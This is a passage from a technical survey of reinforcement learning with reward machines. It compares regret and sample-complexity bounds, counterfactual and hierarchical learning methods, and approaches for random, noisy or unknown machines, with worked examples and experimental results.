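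Pooling the counts also saved computing time. For 100,000 steps in the 20-cell RiverSwim, UCRL2 took 137 seconds and UCRL-RM-L1 took 48.

All of these tasks are patrols with two to four machine states, and their restricted diameters are close to D×. The experiments support the claim that pooling helps, but they do not test the larger savings that small restricted diameters should bring.

### Distance to the reward

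The main objection to all of these bounds is that the diameter doesn't depend on where the reward is. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for ten correct events in a row can raise D× enormously, even if an agent could ignore the bonus and lose almost no reward.

Newer bounds replace the diameter with a quantity that depends on the rewards. It is based on the bias function h*, which *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as a complement to the average reward. The average gives the long-run rate of reward, and the bias measures how much more or less an agent collects because of where it starts. The span H is the difference between the largest and the smallest bias:

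H = max over states s of h*(s) − min over states s of h*(s).

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) uses the argument from the UCRL2 analysis to show that the span is never larger than the diameter. The span can be much smaller. In the corridor patrol, the best starting state is (q_L, 1), where the next action earns 1. The worst is (q_R, 1), which is 10 steps from (q_L, 1). The agent earns 0.1 per step on average, so a 10-step delay reduces its total reward by 1. The span H is therefore 1, while the diameter D× is 10. The bonus of 0.01 for ten events in a row changes the bias by at most 0.01.

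For ordinary MDPs, the best possible regret in terms of the span is of order √(H·SAT). With S = QO, the patrol on the 5 × 5 grid gives these values, again without constants, logarithms or √T:

| Quantity | 4 machine states | 40 machine states |
|---|---|---|
| D× | 24 | 168 |
| Span H | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| UCRL2 bound | 4,800 | 336,000 |
| UCRL-RM-L1 bound, both terms | 1,024 | 8,368 |
| Span bound, √(H·QO·A) | 22 | 64 |

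The span stays close to 1 however long the cycle is, because the agent can never lose much more than one reward. The span bound is far smaller than the bound for UCRL-RM, even though the span bound doesn't use the machine's structure.

A longer cycle still makes the task harder. With 40 machine states, the best policy earns 1 reward in 160 steps instead of 1 in 16. To get within a tenth of the optimum, the learner needs an ε of 1/1,600 instead of 1/160. The requirement H·QO·A/ε² then rises from about 13 million steps to about 10 billion. Part of the difficulty that D× measures as distance is therefore included in this requirement through the need for a smaller ε.

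### Algorithms that use the span

Zhang and Ji were the first to reach the best possible regret in terms of the span, but their algorithm needs to know H and has no known efficient implementation. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed both restrictions. If the agent often travels back and forth between two states, their algorithm uses the reward collected on the way to estimate the difference in bias, which is how much better one state is than the other. The planner then considers only bias values that fit these estimates.

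According to Zamir and colleagues, the guarantee matches the best possible rate only for T of at least H¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰, which is about 10⁹³ steps for the four-corner patrol. Their own algorithm needs only H²·S³·A steps, apart from constants and logarithms, or about 6 million for the same task. It limits the spread of the estimated values to a chosen maximum, and it solves its planning problem fully after each update instead of taking a single step towards the solution.

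Knowing H in advance helps at the beginning. Zamir and colleagues proved that an algorithm that isn't given H must in some cases incur an additional penalty of order H²·SA, while one that is given H can keep this penalty proportional to H. For deterministic systems, their nearly constant regret is of order H·SA if the algorithm is given H. For the four-corner patrol with reliable moves, H·SA is 500.

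Boone and Zhang's experiments also suggest that prior knowledge matters in practice. In a five-cell RiverSwim, their method did almost exactly as well as the older algorithms it was meant to improve on, because most of the regret arose before the agent had learned anything about the bias. In a three-cell RiverSwim, they told the algorithm that each cell was better than the one before by at least a given amount, and the early regret fell sharply. The designer of a reward machine may have similar knowledge, for example that a patrol robot is better off in corner D when D is next than when A is next.

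### Finding a good policy with a simulator

The span also determines how much data a learner needs to find one good policy. In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024), the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. The number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best is of order

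SA·H/ε²,

and no method can do better in general, apart from logarithms. For the corridor patrol with ε = 0.01, this is about 240,000 samples.

The span still affects how much experience the learner needs when a simulator lets it sample any state without first reaching it. This is because a small error in the transition probabilities leads to a large error in the predicted reward if the possible next states differ greatly in value.

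The 2024 method needs H as an input, but no method can in general estimate H to within a constant factor from a reasonable number of samples. In 2025, Zurek and Chen achieved the same rate without this input. Their algorithm solves the task with several discount factors and keeps the policy with the best guaranteed average reward. A further version can return a slightly worse policy with a much smaller span if that policy is easier to learn. This suits tasks with a small bonus that is hard to reach, because the learner can ignore the bonus unless ε is small enough for it to matter.

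Span bounds also cover some systems with an infinite diameter, such as the corridor patrol with events on arrival, without the designer having to delete any pairs first. Real traps still rule out a guarantee of low regret. Even then, Zurek and Chen can find a good policy with a simulator, but the number of samples grows with H + B, where B is the longest average time any policy takes to settle into states it keeps revisiting.

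One weakness of the span is that it depends on the exact transition probabilities. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* considers planners that guard against errors in these probabilities. The span for the estimated probabilities can be entirely different from the span for the robust problem, so a small value for one does not guarantee a small value for the other.

None of these span-based methods pools visits across machine states. UCRL-RM does, but its bound still depends on distances that may be unrelated to the reward.

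## Choosing an algorithm for episodic or discounted tasks

UCRL-RM is designed for endless tasks and long-run average reward. Most experiments with reward machines use episodes or discounting instead, and other algorithms fit these settings better. These algorithms differ in what the agent learns from each step, how it explores and how much it has to know about the machine.

### The baseline: Q-learning on the combined system

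Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of action values. The entry v(q, o, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in the pair (q, o) and acting optimally afterwards. When a step earns reward r and leads to (q′, o′), the program moves one entry towards a new estimate:

v(q, o, a) ← (1 − α)·v(q, o, a) + α·[r + γ·max over a′ of v(q′, o′, a′)].

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. If it tries every action in every pair infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the values converge to the correct ones.

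Q-learning requires the current machine state as input but doesn't use the machine's table, so, like UCRL2 on the combined system, it learns about each move separately for every machine state. In the corridor patrol, an agent that starts in (q_R, 1) with all values at zero learns nothing about rewards until it completes a round, which takes at least 11 steps.

### Counterfactual updates

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a small change called CRM, short for "counterfactual experiences for reward machines". After each step, the program has the action, the label, and the environment states before and after the step. It uses these and the machine's table to compute the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced in every other machine state. It then updates the action values for all the machine states.

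Suppose the agent in the corridor patrol starts in (q_R, 1) and chooses "right". The label is {left end}, and the agent moves to cell 2. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values at zero, CRM makes two updates:

| Machine state | Reward | Next pair | New value of "right" in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_R (actual) | 0 | (q_R, 2) | 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0) = 0 |
| q_L (counterfactual) | 1 | (q_R, 2) | 0.5 · (1 + 0.9 · 0) = 0.5 |

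If the agent then goes back to cell 1, the value of "left" in (q_L, 2) rises to 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.225. After two steps, the table contains the end of the route to the reward, even though the machine has never been in q_L.

The counterfactual updates are valid because the machine state doesn't affect the environment's transitions, which is also why UCRL-RM can pool its counts. Tabular CRM therefore converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. CRM works only with off-policy methods, which can learn from actions their current policy would not have chosen.

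QRM, the forerunner of CRM, comes from the 2018 paper that introduced reward machines. It keeps a separate set of action values for each machine state. When these values are stored in tables, the two methods are identical. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that receives the machine state as an input. In a test by Toro Icarte and colleagues, both performed about equally well, but CRM needed a larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units instead of six layers of 64. CRM is much easier to add to existing software, because the program only has to store the extra experiences alongside the real ones.

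*Do It for HER* (2026) extends CRM with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Each real trajectory then yields 2Q artificial ones. *About Time* (2025) applies counterfactual updates to machines with clocks, so the agent also learns from what would have happened if it had waited for a different length of time. In its experiments, these updates raised the reward and shortened the episodes.

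CRM changes what the agent learns from a step, but not how it explores. If the reward is far away and the agent finds it only through random actions, the search can still take a very long time.

### Hierarchical learning

Toro Icarte and colleagues also proposed HRM, which splits the task into parts. It learns one sub-policy for each arrow in the machine and a high-level policy that chooses between them:

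1. The high-level policy looks at the current pair (q, o) and picks an arrow out of q.
2. The sub-policy for that arrow controls the agent until the machine changes state.
3. The sub-policy receives the usual reward, plus a bonus if the machine moved along the chosen arrow. It can also receive a penalty if the machine moved elsewhere.
4. The high-level policy learns from the machine's reward alone.

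Every step updates all the sub-policies, as in CRM. If the agent has to fetch coffee and mail in either order, the high-level policy can learn to start with whichever is closer.

Each sub-policy is trained to complete its own transition in the reward machine as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of the corridor and has to bring coffee from a machine in cell 1 or cell 5 to an office in cell 6.

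| Route | Moves to the coffee | Moves to the office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through cell 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Through cell 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for getting coffee is worth 0.9 after one move and 0.73 after three, so the sub-policy goes to cell 1. The high-level policy can't correct this, because getting coffee from either coffee machine follows the same arrow. More training doesn't help either. The designer could give the reward machine a separate state for each source of coffee, which would let the high-level policy choose between them.

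Recent theory confirms this limit. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves that Q-learning over sub-policies from reward machines converges to the best way of choosing among them, but whether the result is optimal overall depends on the sub-policies. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish two losses from committing to a sub-task. The agent may carry on when it should switch, and the commitment also distorts what it learns. In the coffee example, letting the agent switch early would not help, because its only sub-policy for getting coffee would still head for cell 1.

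### The 2022 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four environments. In 60 runs on an office grid, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally, while HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. The ranking was the same on a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, but the gap to plain Q-learning, which had little chance of finding the rarer rewards, was larger. In the world of moving coloured balls, where all methods used neural networks, CRM again ended with the best policies.

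In the HalfCheetah lap task, the simulated robot had 1,000 steps per episode. CRM averaged 9 laps and HRM about 6. HRM ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while CRM learned to slow down before turning. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

In the other task, the robot had to pass four points in a line and reach a fifth, and only the fifth gave a large reward. HRM did best, reaching the fifth point in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and needed 120 steps in some runs. A robot that never gets near the last point earns no large reward in any machine state, so counterfactual updates add little. HRM gives bonuses for progress at every point, and in this task the fastest way to each point is also close to the best way overall.

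How much HRM's detours lower its score depends on the measure. Suppose the best policy takes 100 steps and HRM takes 104. HRM then earns 96% of the best average reward per step, but 66% of the best discounted reward with γ = 0.9, and 41% with γ = 0.8.

Extra updates also take computing time:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
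| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Coloured balls, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |

With several tasks, CRM and HRM update the machine states of every task after each step, which explains the large increases in computation. This matters little if the agent is a physical robot and each step is expensive.

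None of these methods has a proven bound on the number of steps it needs. The convergence theorem for CRM guarantees only that it converges as the number of steps goes to infinity.

### Fixed-length episodes: UCBVI-PRM

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give such a limit for episodes of fixed length H (a different quantity from the span in the average-reward bounds). Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, handles probabilistic machines but must be given the machine's transition probabilities and rewards, so it learns only the environment's transition probabilities.

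In the warehouse example, a robot picks up an item and delivers it. The item is not ready with probability 0.2, and the delivery location is occupied with probability 0.1. In either case, the robot has to wait.

In each episode, UCBVI-PRM takes the following steps:

1. Like UCRL-RM, it counts the environment's transitions and pools the counts from all machine states.
2. It combines the observed frequencies with the machine's known probabilities to estimate the combined system.
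3. It works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first and computes the value V of each pair. It adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value at each step.

Adding a bonus makes planning simpler than UCRL-RM's search for the most favourable transition probabilities.

The size of the bonus depends on a quantity called W. Suppose the agent takes action a in the pair (q, o) and the environment moves to o′. Then

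W(q, o, a, o′) = Σ over q′ of τ(q′ | q, L(o, a, o′)) · V(q′, o′).

W is the expected value once the environment has moved but before the outcome of the machine's random move is known. The main part of the bonus is

√(8·ι·Var(W) / N(o, a)), with ι = ln(6QOAT/δ),

where Var(W) is the variance of W over the possible next environment states, N(o, a) is the number of visits and δ is the accepted probability of error.

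For example, suppose the robot stays at the pickup location and tries to get the item. The rest of the episode is worth 0.6 with the item and 0.1 without it. For an algorithm that treats the combined system as an ordinary MDP, there are two possible outcomes, with a variance of 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.5² = 0.04. But the environment state is certain to stay the same, so W always equals 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.5 and has a variance of zero. The main part of the bonus disappears because the odds of getting the item are already known and don't have to be estimated from experience.

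### The regret bound and its lower-order terms

Lin and Zhang proved that, with high probability, the regret after T steps is at most

72·ι·√(HOAT) + 2500·ι²·H²O²A^1.5 + 4H·√(ι·T).

The bound's leading term is of order √(HOAT), and the number of machine states, Q, appears only in the logarithm ι. An algorithm that ignores the machine's structure can't do better than order √(HQOAT) in general, so for a machine with 40 states the leading term is smaller by a factor of about 6. The earlier UCRL-RM bound for episodes is of order H·√(OAT), a factor of √H larger. Bourel and colleagues had also proved a lower bound of order √(HOAT) for deterministic machines, so the leading term can't be improved except by logarithmic factors.

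The other terms are smaller only if OA ≥ H and T ≥ H³O³A². For a 4 × 4 warehouse with five actions and 12 steps per episode, the second condition requires about 177 million steps. The constants are also large enough that the middle term is about a billion, even without logarithms. A learner can lose at most 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first billion steps.

Ordinary MDPs don't need such a long initial period. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a bound for them that has the best possible order from the first episode. But applying it to the combined system would bring back the factor Q.

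### Experiments with UCBVI-PRM

Lin and Zhang tested UCBVI-PRM on RiverSwim with a deterministic machine that rewards visits to both ends. With 5 cells and 10 steps per episode, it had no clear advantage over the two versions of UCRL-RM. Its advantage was larger with 10 cells and 20 steps and with 15 cells and 30 steps, as the √H difference between the bounds suggests. They also compared it with UCBVI, the algorithm it is based on, run on the combined system. In warehouses from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, UCBVI-PRM had lower regret, and the gap grew with the size of the problem.

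However, Lin and Zhang found that all the algorithms explored too much with the settings in the theorems, so they tried six reduced settings for each. For UCBVI-PRM and UCBVI, the best was a thousandth of the theoretical bonus, which was the smallest they tried. The regret bound does not cover a bonus this small. For the two versions of UCRL-RM, they used a half and a tenth of the theoretical confidence sets, because planning failed to converge with smaller ones. The comparison of UCBVI-PRM with UCBVI is more informative than the one with UCRL-RM, because UCBVI-PRM and UCBVI used the same reduction.

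### Exploring before the machine exists

A designer may want to collect data first and write the machine later, or try several machines in the same environment. Lin and Zhang show that this is possible for any reward that depends on history:

1. For each environment state, the learner finds policies that visit it as often as possible.
2. It then picks from these policies at random, follows them and records what happens.
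3. From this data, it estimates the environment's transition probabilities.
4. Once the designer supplies a reward, a planner computes a policy for the estimated environment.

For reward machines, the planner can be ordinary value iteration on the combined system. For other kinds of reward, the result also depends on how good the planner is.

If G is the largest expected reward in an episode, the number of episodes needed for a policy within ε of the best is of order

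O⁵A³H²G²/ε² + O⁴AH⁴G/ε,

apart from logarithms. For the 4 × 4 warehouse with G = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.9 trillion episodes. A formula that Lin and Zhang cite for Markovian rewards gives about 220 million. The difference arises because their proof adds up the errors in all the individual transition probabilities. With Markovian rewards, it is enough to bound the effect of these errors on the expected value of the next state, which is usually much smaller. The result is therefore useful mainly as proof that one set of data can serve every possible machine.

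### Discounted rewards: QR-Max

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) introduced QR-Max, an algorithm for discounted rewards that is based on the older R-Max. R-Max treats an action in a state as unknown until the agent has tried it there m times. Until then, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward forever, which encourages the agent to try unknown actions.

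On the combined system, R-Max has to collect m samples for each machine state, environment state and action, or QOA·m in total. QR-Max keeps two separate sets of counts:

- For the environment, it counts how often the agent has taken each action in each environment state. An action becomes known after m_E visits.
- For the machine, it counts how often the agent has arrived in each environment state with the machine in each state. Such a combination becomes known after m_Q visits, and one visit is enough for a deterministic machine.

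QR-Max has to collect OA·m_E + OQ·m_Q samples in total. On a 15 × 15 grid with four actions, eight machine states, m = m_E = 39 and m_Q = 1, that is 36,900 samples, compared with 280,800 for R-Max.

QR-Max learns the machine's table as it goes, and needs to observe only the current machine state and the reward. A variant, QR-MaxRM, is given the table in advance and also makes counterfactual updates.

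Trapasso and colleagues proved a PAC guarantee for QR-Max. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is more than ε worse than the best policy on at most O((h·U/p)·log(U/δ)) steps. U is the total of the two counts, h is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting, and p = ε(1 − γ)/(2R_max), where R_max is the largest reward.

*EUBRL* (2025) points out that neither this guarantee nor low regret implies the other, since regret measures how much the agent loses and this guarantee limits how often it loses more than ε. So one can't rank UCBVI-PRM and QR-Max by comparing their formulas.

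### How the number of steps changes with the machine

The largest systematic comparison, by Trapasso and colleagues, used versions of the office grid. They combined each of five maps with seven machines and published step counts for 17 of the 35 pairs. The agent sometimes slipped sideways when it moved, and stepping on a decoration ended the episode. The table shows the average number of training steps needed to match the optimal policy on a 15 × 15 map. The counts of machine states include the final state.

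| Task | Machine states | Q-learning | QRM | R-Max | R-Max, machine known | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 501,559 | 297,975 | 201,731 | 73,832 | 98,663 | 33,815 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 5 | 1,105,417 | 406,122 | 388,562 | 111,349 | 110,808 | 21,856 |
| Patrol four locations | 5 | 1,466,896 | 449,594 | 495,878 | 107,115 | 112,165 | 21,869 |
| Patrol, then deliver both | 9 | 5,471,046 | 891,160 | 1,581,301 | 128,950 | 159,597 | 14,717 |

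Q-learning needs 11 times as many steps for the longest task as for the shortest, R-Max 8 times, QRM 3 times and QR-Max 1.6 times. The separate counts explain most of this difference. But the total of QR-Max's two counts rises by only about 4%, so counting alone doesn't explain why QR-Max needs more steps for the longest task. The agent also has to travel further, since it can't reach the later machine states until it has completed the earlier parts of the task. The optimal policy takes 56 steps on average for the coffee task and 156 for the longest one.

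The last column shows that QR-MaxRM, surprisingly, gets faster as the machine grows. QR-Max needs about 3 times as many steps as QR-MaxRM with three machine states, 5 times as many with five and 11 times as many with nine. The ratios on the two smaller maps are similar. This would happen if the program counted each real step once for every machine state. An action would then reach the threshold of 39 visits after 13 real visits with three machine states, 8 with five and 5 with nine. R-Max with a known machine also shares every step between machine states, yet it needs about as many steps as QR-Max. Much of QR-MaxRM's advantage may therefore come from an effectively lower threshold, which QR-Max could also use. Trapasso and colleagues note that training time grows roughly in proportion to this threshold.

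The threshold of 39 was chosen by experiment. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and rewards up to 1, the proof would require at least 13 million visits to each action on this map. As with UCBVI-PRM, the guarantee doesn't cover the version tested.

Optimistic exploration helped greatly on a maze-like map with two coffee machines. Coffee from the nearer machine earned a reward of 1, and coffee from the other earned 1,000. QR-Max learned to fetch the higher-reward coffee in about 20,000 steps, and three versions of UCBVI needed between 80,000 and 101,000. QRM, which explores through random actions, needed 9.9 million because it kept returning to the nearer machine.

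Trapasso and colleagues handle continuous environment states by grouping similar states into buckets and running QR-Max on the buckets. In their tests, this method came close to the optimum in about 50 episodes, while a deep network took more than 500. The guarantee then holds only if the states in each bucket are close together and behave alike.

### What replaces the diameter

The bounds for UCBVI-PRM and QR-Max don't depend on the diameter. In the analysis of UCRL2, the diameter limits how much two states can differ in value. In an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two states can't differ by more than H, however far apart the states are. With discounting, they can't differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). H and 1/(1 − γ) therefore take the place of the diameter.

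But the designer has to choose H or γ so that the agent can complete the machine's path to the reward. In the corridor patrol, 10-step episodes are too short for any reward, so every learner has zero regret and the bound holds trivially. The chain of ten right events in a row takes 2,046 steps on average. In a 100-step episode, the agent reaches the end of the chain about 4% of the time whatever it does, so its regret is also zero even though it almost always fails.

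The four-corner patrol on the 5 × 5 grid shows the cost of a sufficient horizon. An agent that starts in corner A can complete one lap on step 13 and ten laps on step 157. If the regret is of order √(HOAT), the loss per episode falls below ε after about H³OA/ε² steps. With discounting, one can ask how large γ has to be for the reward to keep half its value:

| Reward for | Smallest H | Steps needed for ε = 0.1 | γ for half the value | 1/(1 − γ) |
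|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lap | 13 | 22 million | 0.944 | 18 |
| Ten laps | 157 | 39 billion | 0.9956 | 226 |

The steps leave out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. For discounted rewards, *EUBRL* cites a lower bound on the number of samples that grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. Going from one lap to ten multiplies this factor by about 2,000, close to the increase in the episodic case. For a given H or γ, the bounds hardly depend on the number of machine states, but a longer machine usually requires a larger H or γ.

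If γ is too small, a guarantee of near-optimality can be meaningless. Trapasso and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for QR-Max. At that γ, a reward of 1 that arrives after 156 steps, the average for the longest task on the 15 × 15 map, has a discounted value of less than one ten-millionth. With ε = 0.1, a policy that never attempts the task can therefore count as near-optimal. The step counts above are more informative here because they come from a direct comparison with the optimal policy.

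Setting H too large also causes problems. Trapasso and colleagues note that it inflates the bonuses in algorithms like UCBVI and slows learning by a factor between H² and H⁴. For these algorithms, they set H to the known length of the optimal path plus a margin, but a designer usually doesn't know that length in a new environment. A rough map is often enough to estimate it, though. The calculation that gives the diameter also gives the expected time from the starting pair to the reward, and H should exceed this time by a comfortable margin if moves are random.

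### Matching the method to the task

| Setting | Knowledge of the machine | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Few states, discounting | Current machine state only | QR-Max |
| Few states, discounting | Full table | CRM for simplicity, QR-MaxRM if rewards are hard to find |
| Few states, episodes of fixed length | Full table, including any probabilities | UCBVI-PRM |
| Continuous states or actions | Current machine state only | Deep version of Q-learning on the combined system |
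| Continuous states or actions | Full table | CRM with a neural network |
| Long chain of sub-goals, where the fastest way to each is also good overall | Full table | HRM |
| Endless task, long-run average reward | Full table | UCRL-RM |

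## When the machine is random, noisy or unknown

These methods all need information about the machine that may be unavailable in a real task. The designer may not know how often a random transition succeeds, the sensors that report events may be wrong, or nobody may have written the machine down.

### Unknown transition probabilities

In the laundry task, a designer may know that the washer sometimes fails to start, but not how often. If the agent can see whether it started, the machine state is still visible and only the probabilities are missing. Lin and Zhang's algorithm doesn't cover this case because it must be given the probabilities. Bourel and colleagues extended UCRL-RM to cover it in 2024. Their algorithm, UCRL-PRM, keeps two separate sets of counts:

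- For the environment, it pools the counts from all machine states, as UCRL-RM does.
- For the machine, it counts which machine state follows each pair of machine state and label. It pools these counts from all cells, so if the building had three washers, an attempt at any of them would count.

Each set of counts has its own confidence set, and the algorithm computes a new policy whenever any count doubles. The agent can learn about a machine state only by being in it. Counterfactual updates don't help here, because they need the machine's table to work out what would have happened in the other states.

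Planning is harder than in UCRL-RM. The probability of a next pair is the product of an environment probability and a machine probability. If both are uncertain, the most favourable value of one depends on the value of the other. These problems, called bilinear programs, are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly as they grow.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of two cells, while the machine moves to one of two states. The estimated probability of each cell and each state is 50%, and both confidence sets allow anything from 40% to 60%. Ending in the second cell and second machine state is worth 1, ending in the first cell and first machine state is worth 0.9, and the two mixed outcomes are worth 0.

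| Probability of second cell | Probability of second machine state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.475 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.484 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.456 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.504 |

A planner that starts with both probabilities at 40% and changes one at a time will stop there, because changing either one alone lowers the value, so it never finds the better solution with both at 60%. A planner can try every combination of two probabilities, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of probabilities.

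Bourel and colleagues avoid this by searching a larger set. They treat the next pair as a single random outcome, whose probabilities may differ from the estimate by up to the sum of the two original margins. In the example, each margin is 0.2 (the sum of absolute differences), so the total is 0.4. The planner can then move 0.2 of probability from the worthless outcomes to the best one, which gives an expected value of 0.675. No two separate probabilities between 40% and 60% give a value this high, so the plan is more optimistic than the evidence justifies, and the agent may explore more than necessary. But the larger set still contains the true system with high probability, and UCRL2's simple planning method works on it.

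The regret of the version with these confidence sets, UCRL-PRM-L1, is at most of order

D×·√((O²A + Q²E)·T),

apart from logarithms, where E is the largest number of relevant labels in any machine state. The environment and the machine contribute separate terms to the sum, whereas the UCRL2 bound multiplies Q by O. For the patrol on the 5 × 5 grid, with E = 4 because the learner doesn't know which corner matters in which state, the bounds compare as follows, without constants, logarithms or √T:

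| Algorithm | Knows the machine's transitions | 4 machine states | 40 machine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-RM-L1 | Yes | 1,024 | 8,368 |
| UCRL-PRM-L1 | No | 1,215 | 15,849 |
| UCRL2 | No | 4,800 | 336,000 |

Not knowing the transitions of a small machine adds little to the bound, because most of the bound comes from learning the environment. But with 40 machine states, the machine's term is larger than the environment's, and the bound is almost twice as high as for a known machine. UCRL-PRM doesn't assume that the machine is deterministic, although the patrol machine is. A learner that assumed determinism could learn each transition from a single observation, as QR-Max does.

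The whole bound is proportional to D×. For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues replaced much of this dependence with restricted diameters, but they left doing the same for random machines to future work. The difference matters most for machines like the long two-way cycle. Bourel and colleagues also expect their lower bound to be too low for random machines, because they proved it using a deterministic machine.

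### Misread events

UCRL-PRM still assumes that the labelling function is always right. Real sensors make mistakes, and these matter more when events are rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example on an office grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a coffee machine in the cell. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report of coffee is true is

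0.99·(2/108) / (0.99·(2/108) + 0.01·(106/108)) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the reports are false alarms, because most cells contain no coffee machine.

The agent therefore can't be sure of the machine state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. After every step, it takes each possible pair of machine state and label, looks up the next state in the machine's table, and adds the pair's probability to that next state's total. In this example, after one report of coffee, the belief is about 65% that the agent has coffee and 35% that it does not. The policy chooses an action based on the environment state and this belief.

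The calculation treats every reading as new evidence, which can make the agent overconfident. If it stays next to the coffee machine and gets the same reading twice more, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

How long a mistake lasts depends on the machine's structure. In the corridor patrol, each event merges the two machine states, so the agent knows the machine's state after the next correct reading at either end. The two-way cycle has no merging events, so an agent that misses one event stays off by one state unless the rewards reveal the error.

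### Learning a machine from noisy events

The same group first published a method for learning the machine itself from unreliable events in 2024. The method, Prob-IRM, comes from Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. It alternates between learning a machine and learning a policy:

1. The agent runs an episode and records the probability of each event at each step. It knows for certain whether the episode ended in success, in failure or in neither.
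2. The program turns each record into several definite traces by drawing every event at random with its recorded probability.
3. ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, searches for the machine with the lowest score. The score is the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for every trace that the machine classifies wrongly.
4. The agent trains with this machine. If its beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the program learns a new machine and the agent starts its training again.

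Traces that rarely come up carry small penalties, so ILASP can dismiss them as sensor errors instead of adding states to explain them.

The experiments describe noise by the probability that a reported event is real. This probability can be low even when the sensor is usually right. For coffee on the example grid, 0.8 corresponds to a sensor that is right 99.5% of the time, and 0.5 to one that is right 98.1% of the time. In 2024, with noise in the first event of each task, agents that learned their own machine usually did as well as agents with a handwritten one, and in a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 0.5 and a task with four locations at 0.8 and 0.5. When all three sensors for the coffee task were noisy, learning at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the practical limit was about 0.75.

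The 2026 version replaced tables with neural networks, so it also works with continuous environment states. Parac and colleagues compared it with a method that learns a machine but ignores noise, and with a recurrent network, which has its own memory and uses no machine. They tested values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, again with noise in the first event:

| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise | Recurrent network |
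|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Solved | Worse with noise | Not reliable |
| Coffee and mail | Solved | Worse with noise | Failed |
| Four locations in order | Solved at 1 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Failed with noise | Failed |
| Three coloured balls in order | Solved | Worse with noise | Much slower |
| Three coloured balls, partly in any order | Solved | Worse with noise | Slower, then solved |
| Four coloured balls in order | Solved | Failed even without noise | Failed |

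In the last row, the failure without noise happened because the learner timed out after receiving many conflicting traces at once.

Longer tasks are harder to learn from noisy events. When each reported event was true with probability 0.8, agents could learn to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. At that noise level, three reports are all true 51% of the time, and five are all true 33% of the time. Missed events and false alarms between the locations further reduce the share of correct traces. Noise also increases computing time. For the four-location task, ILASP took less than 1% of the total running time without noise, but 27% on average at 0.8 and 75% in the worst run.

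In one experiment, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct, handwritten one. All the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, so at each step there was a small probability that the agent had found coffee and the office together. With the handwritten machine, these probabilities added up to a belief that the task was finished, and the program ends an episode when this belief reaches 50%. With the learned machine, the belief grew more slowly.

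Weighing traces against simplicity can also produce the wrong machine. Suppose the task is to visit either A or B, the penalties for ignoring traces total 10, and each arrow in the machine adds a penalty of 6. If half the traces end at A and half at B, ignoring one kind adds only 5, which is less than the penalty for a second arrow. The program then learns a machine that accepts only one of the two places. As the balance of traces shifts, it can switch back and forth between two wrong machines forever. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the number of new traces needed for each switch grows exponentially.

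### Hidden machine states

An agent that knows the machine's table and sees every event correctly can work out the machine state. If it doesn't know the table, the machine state is hidden, and the agent is in the same position as the delivery robot without its "request open" variable.

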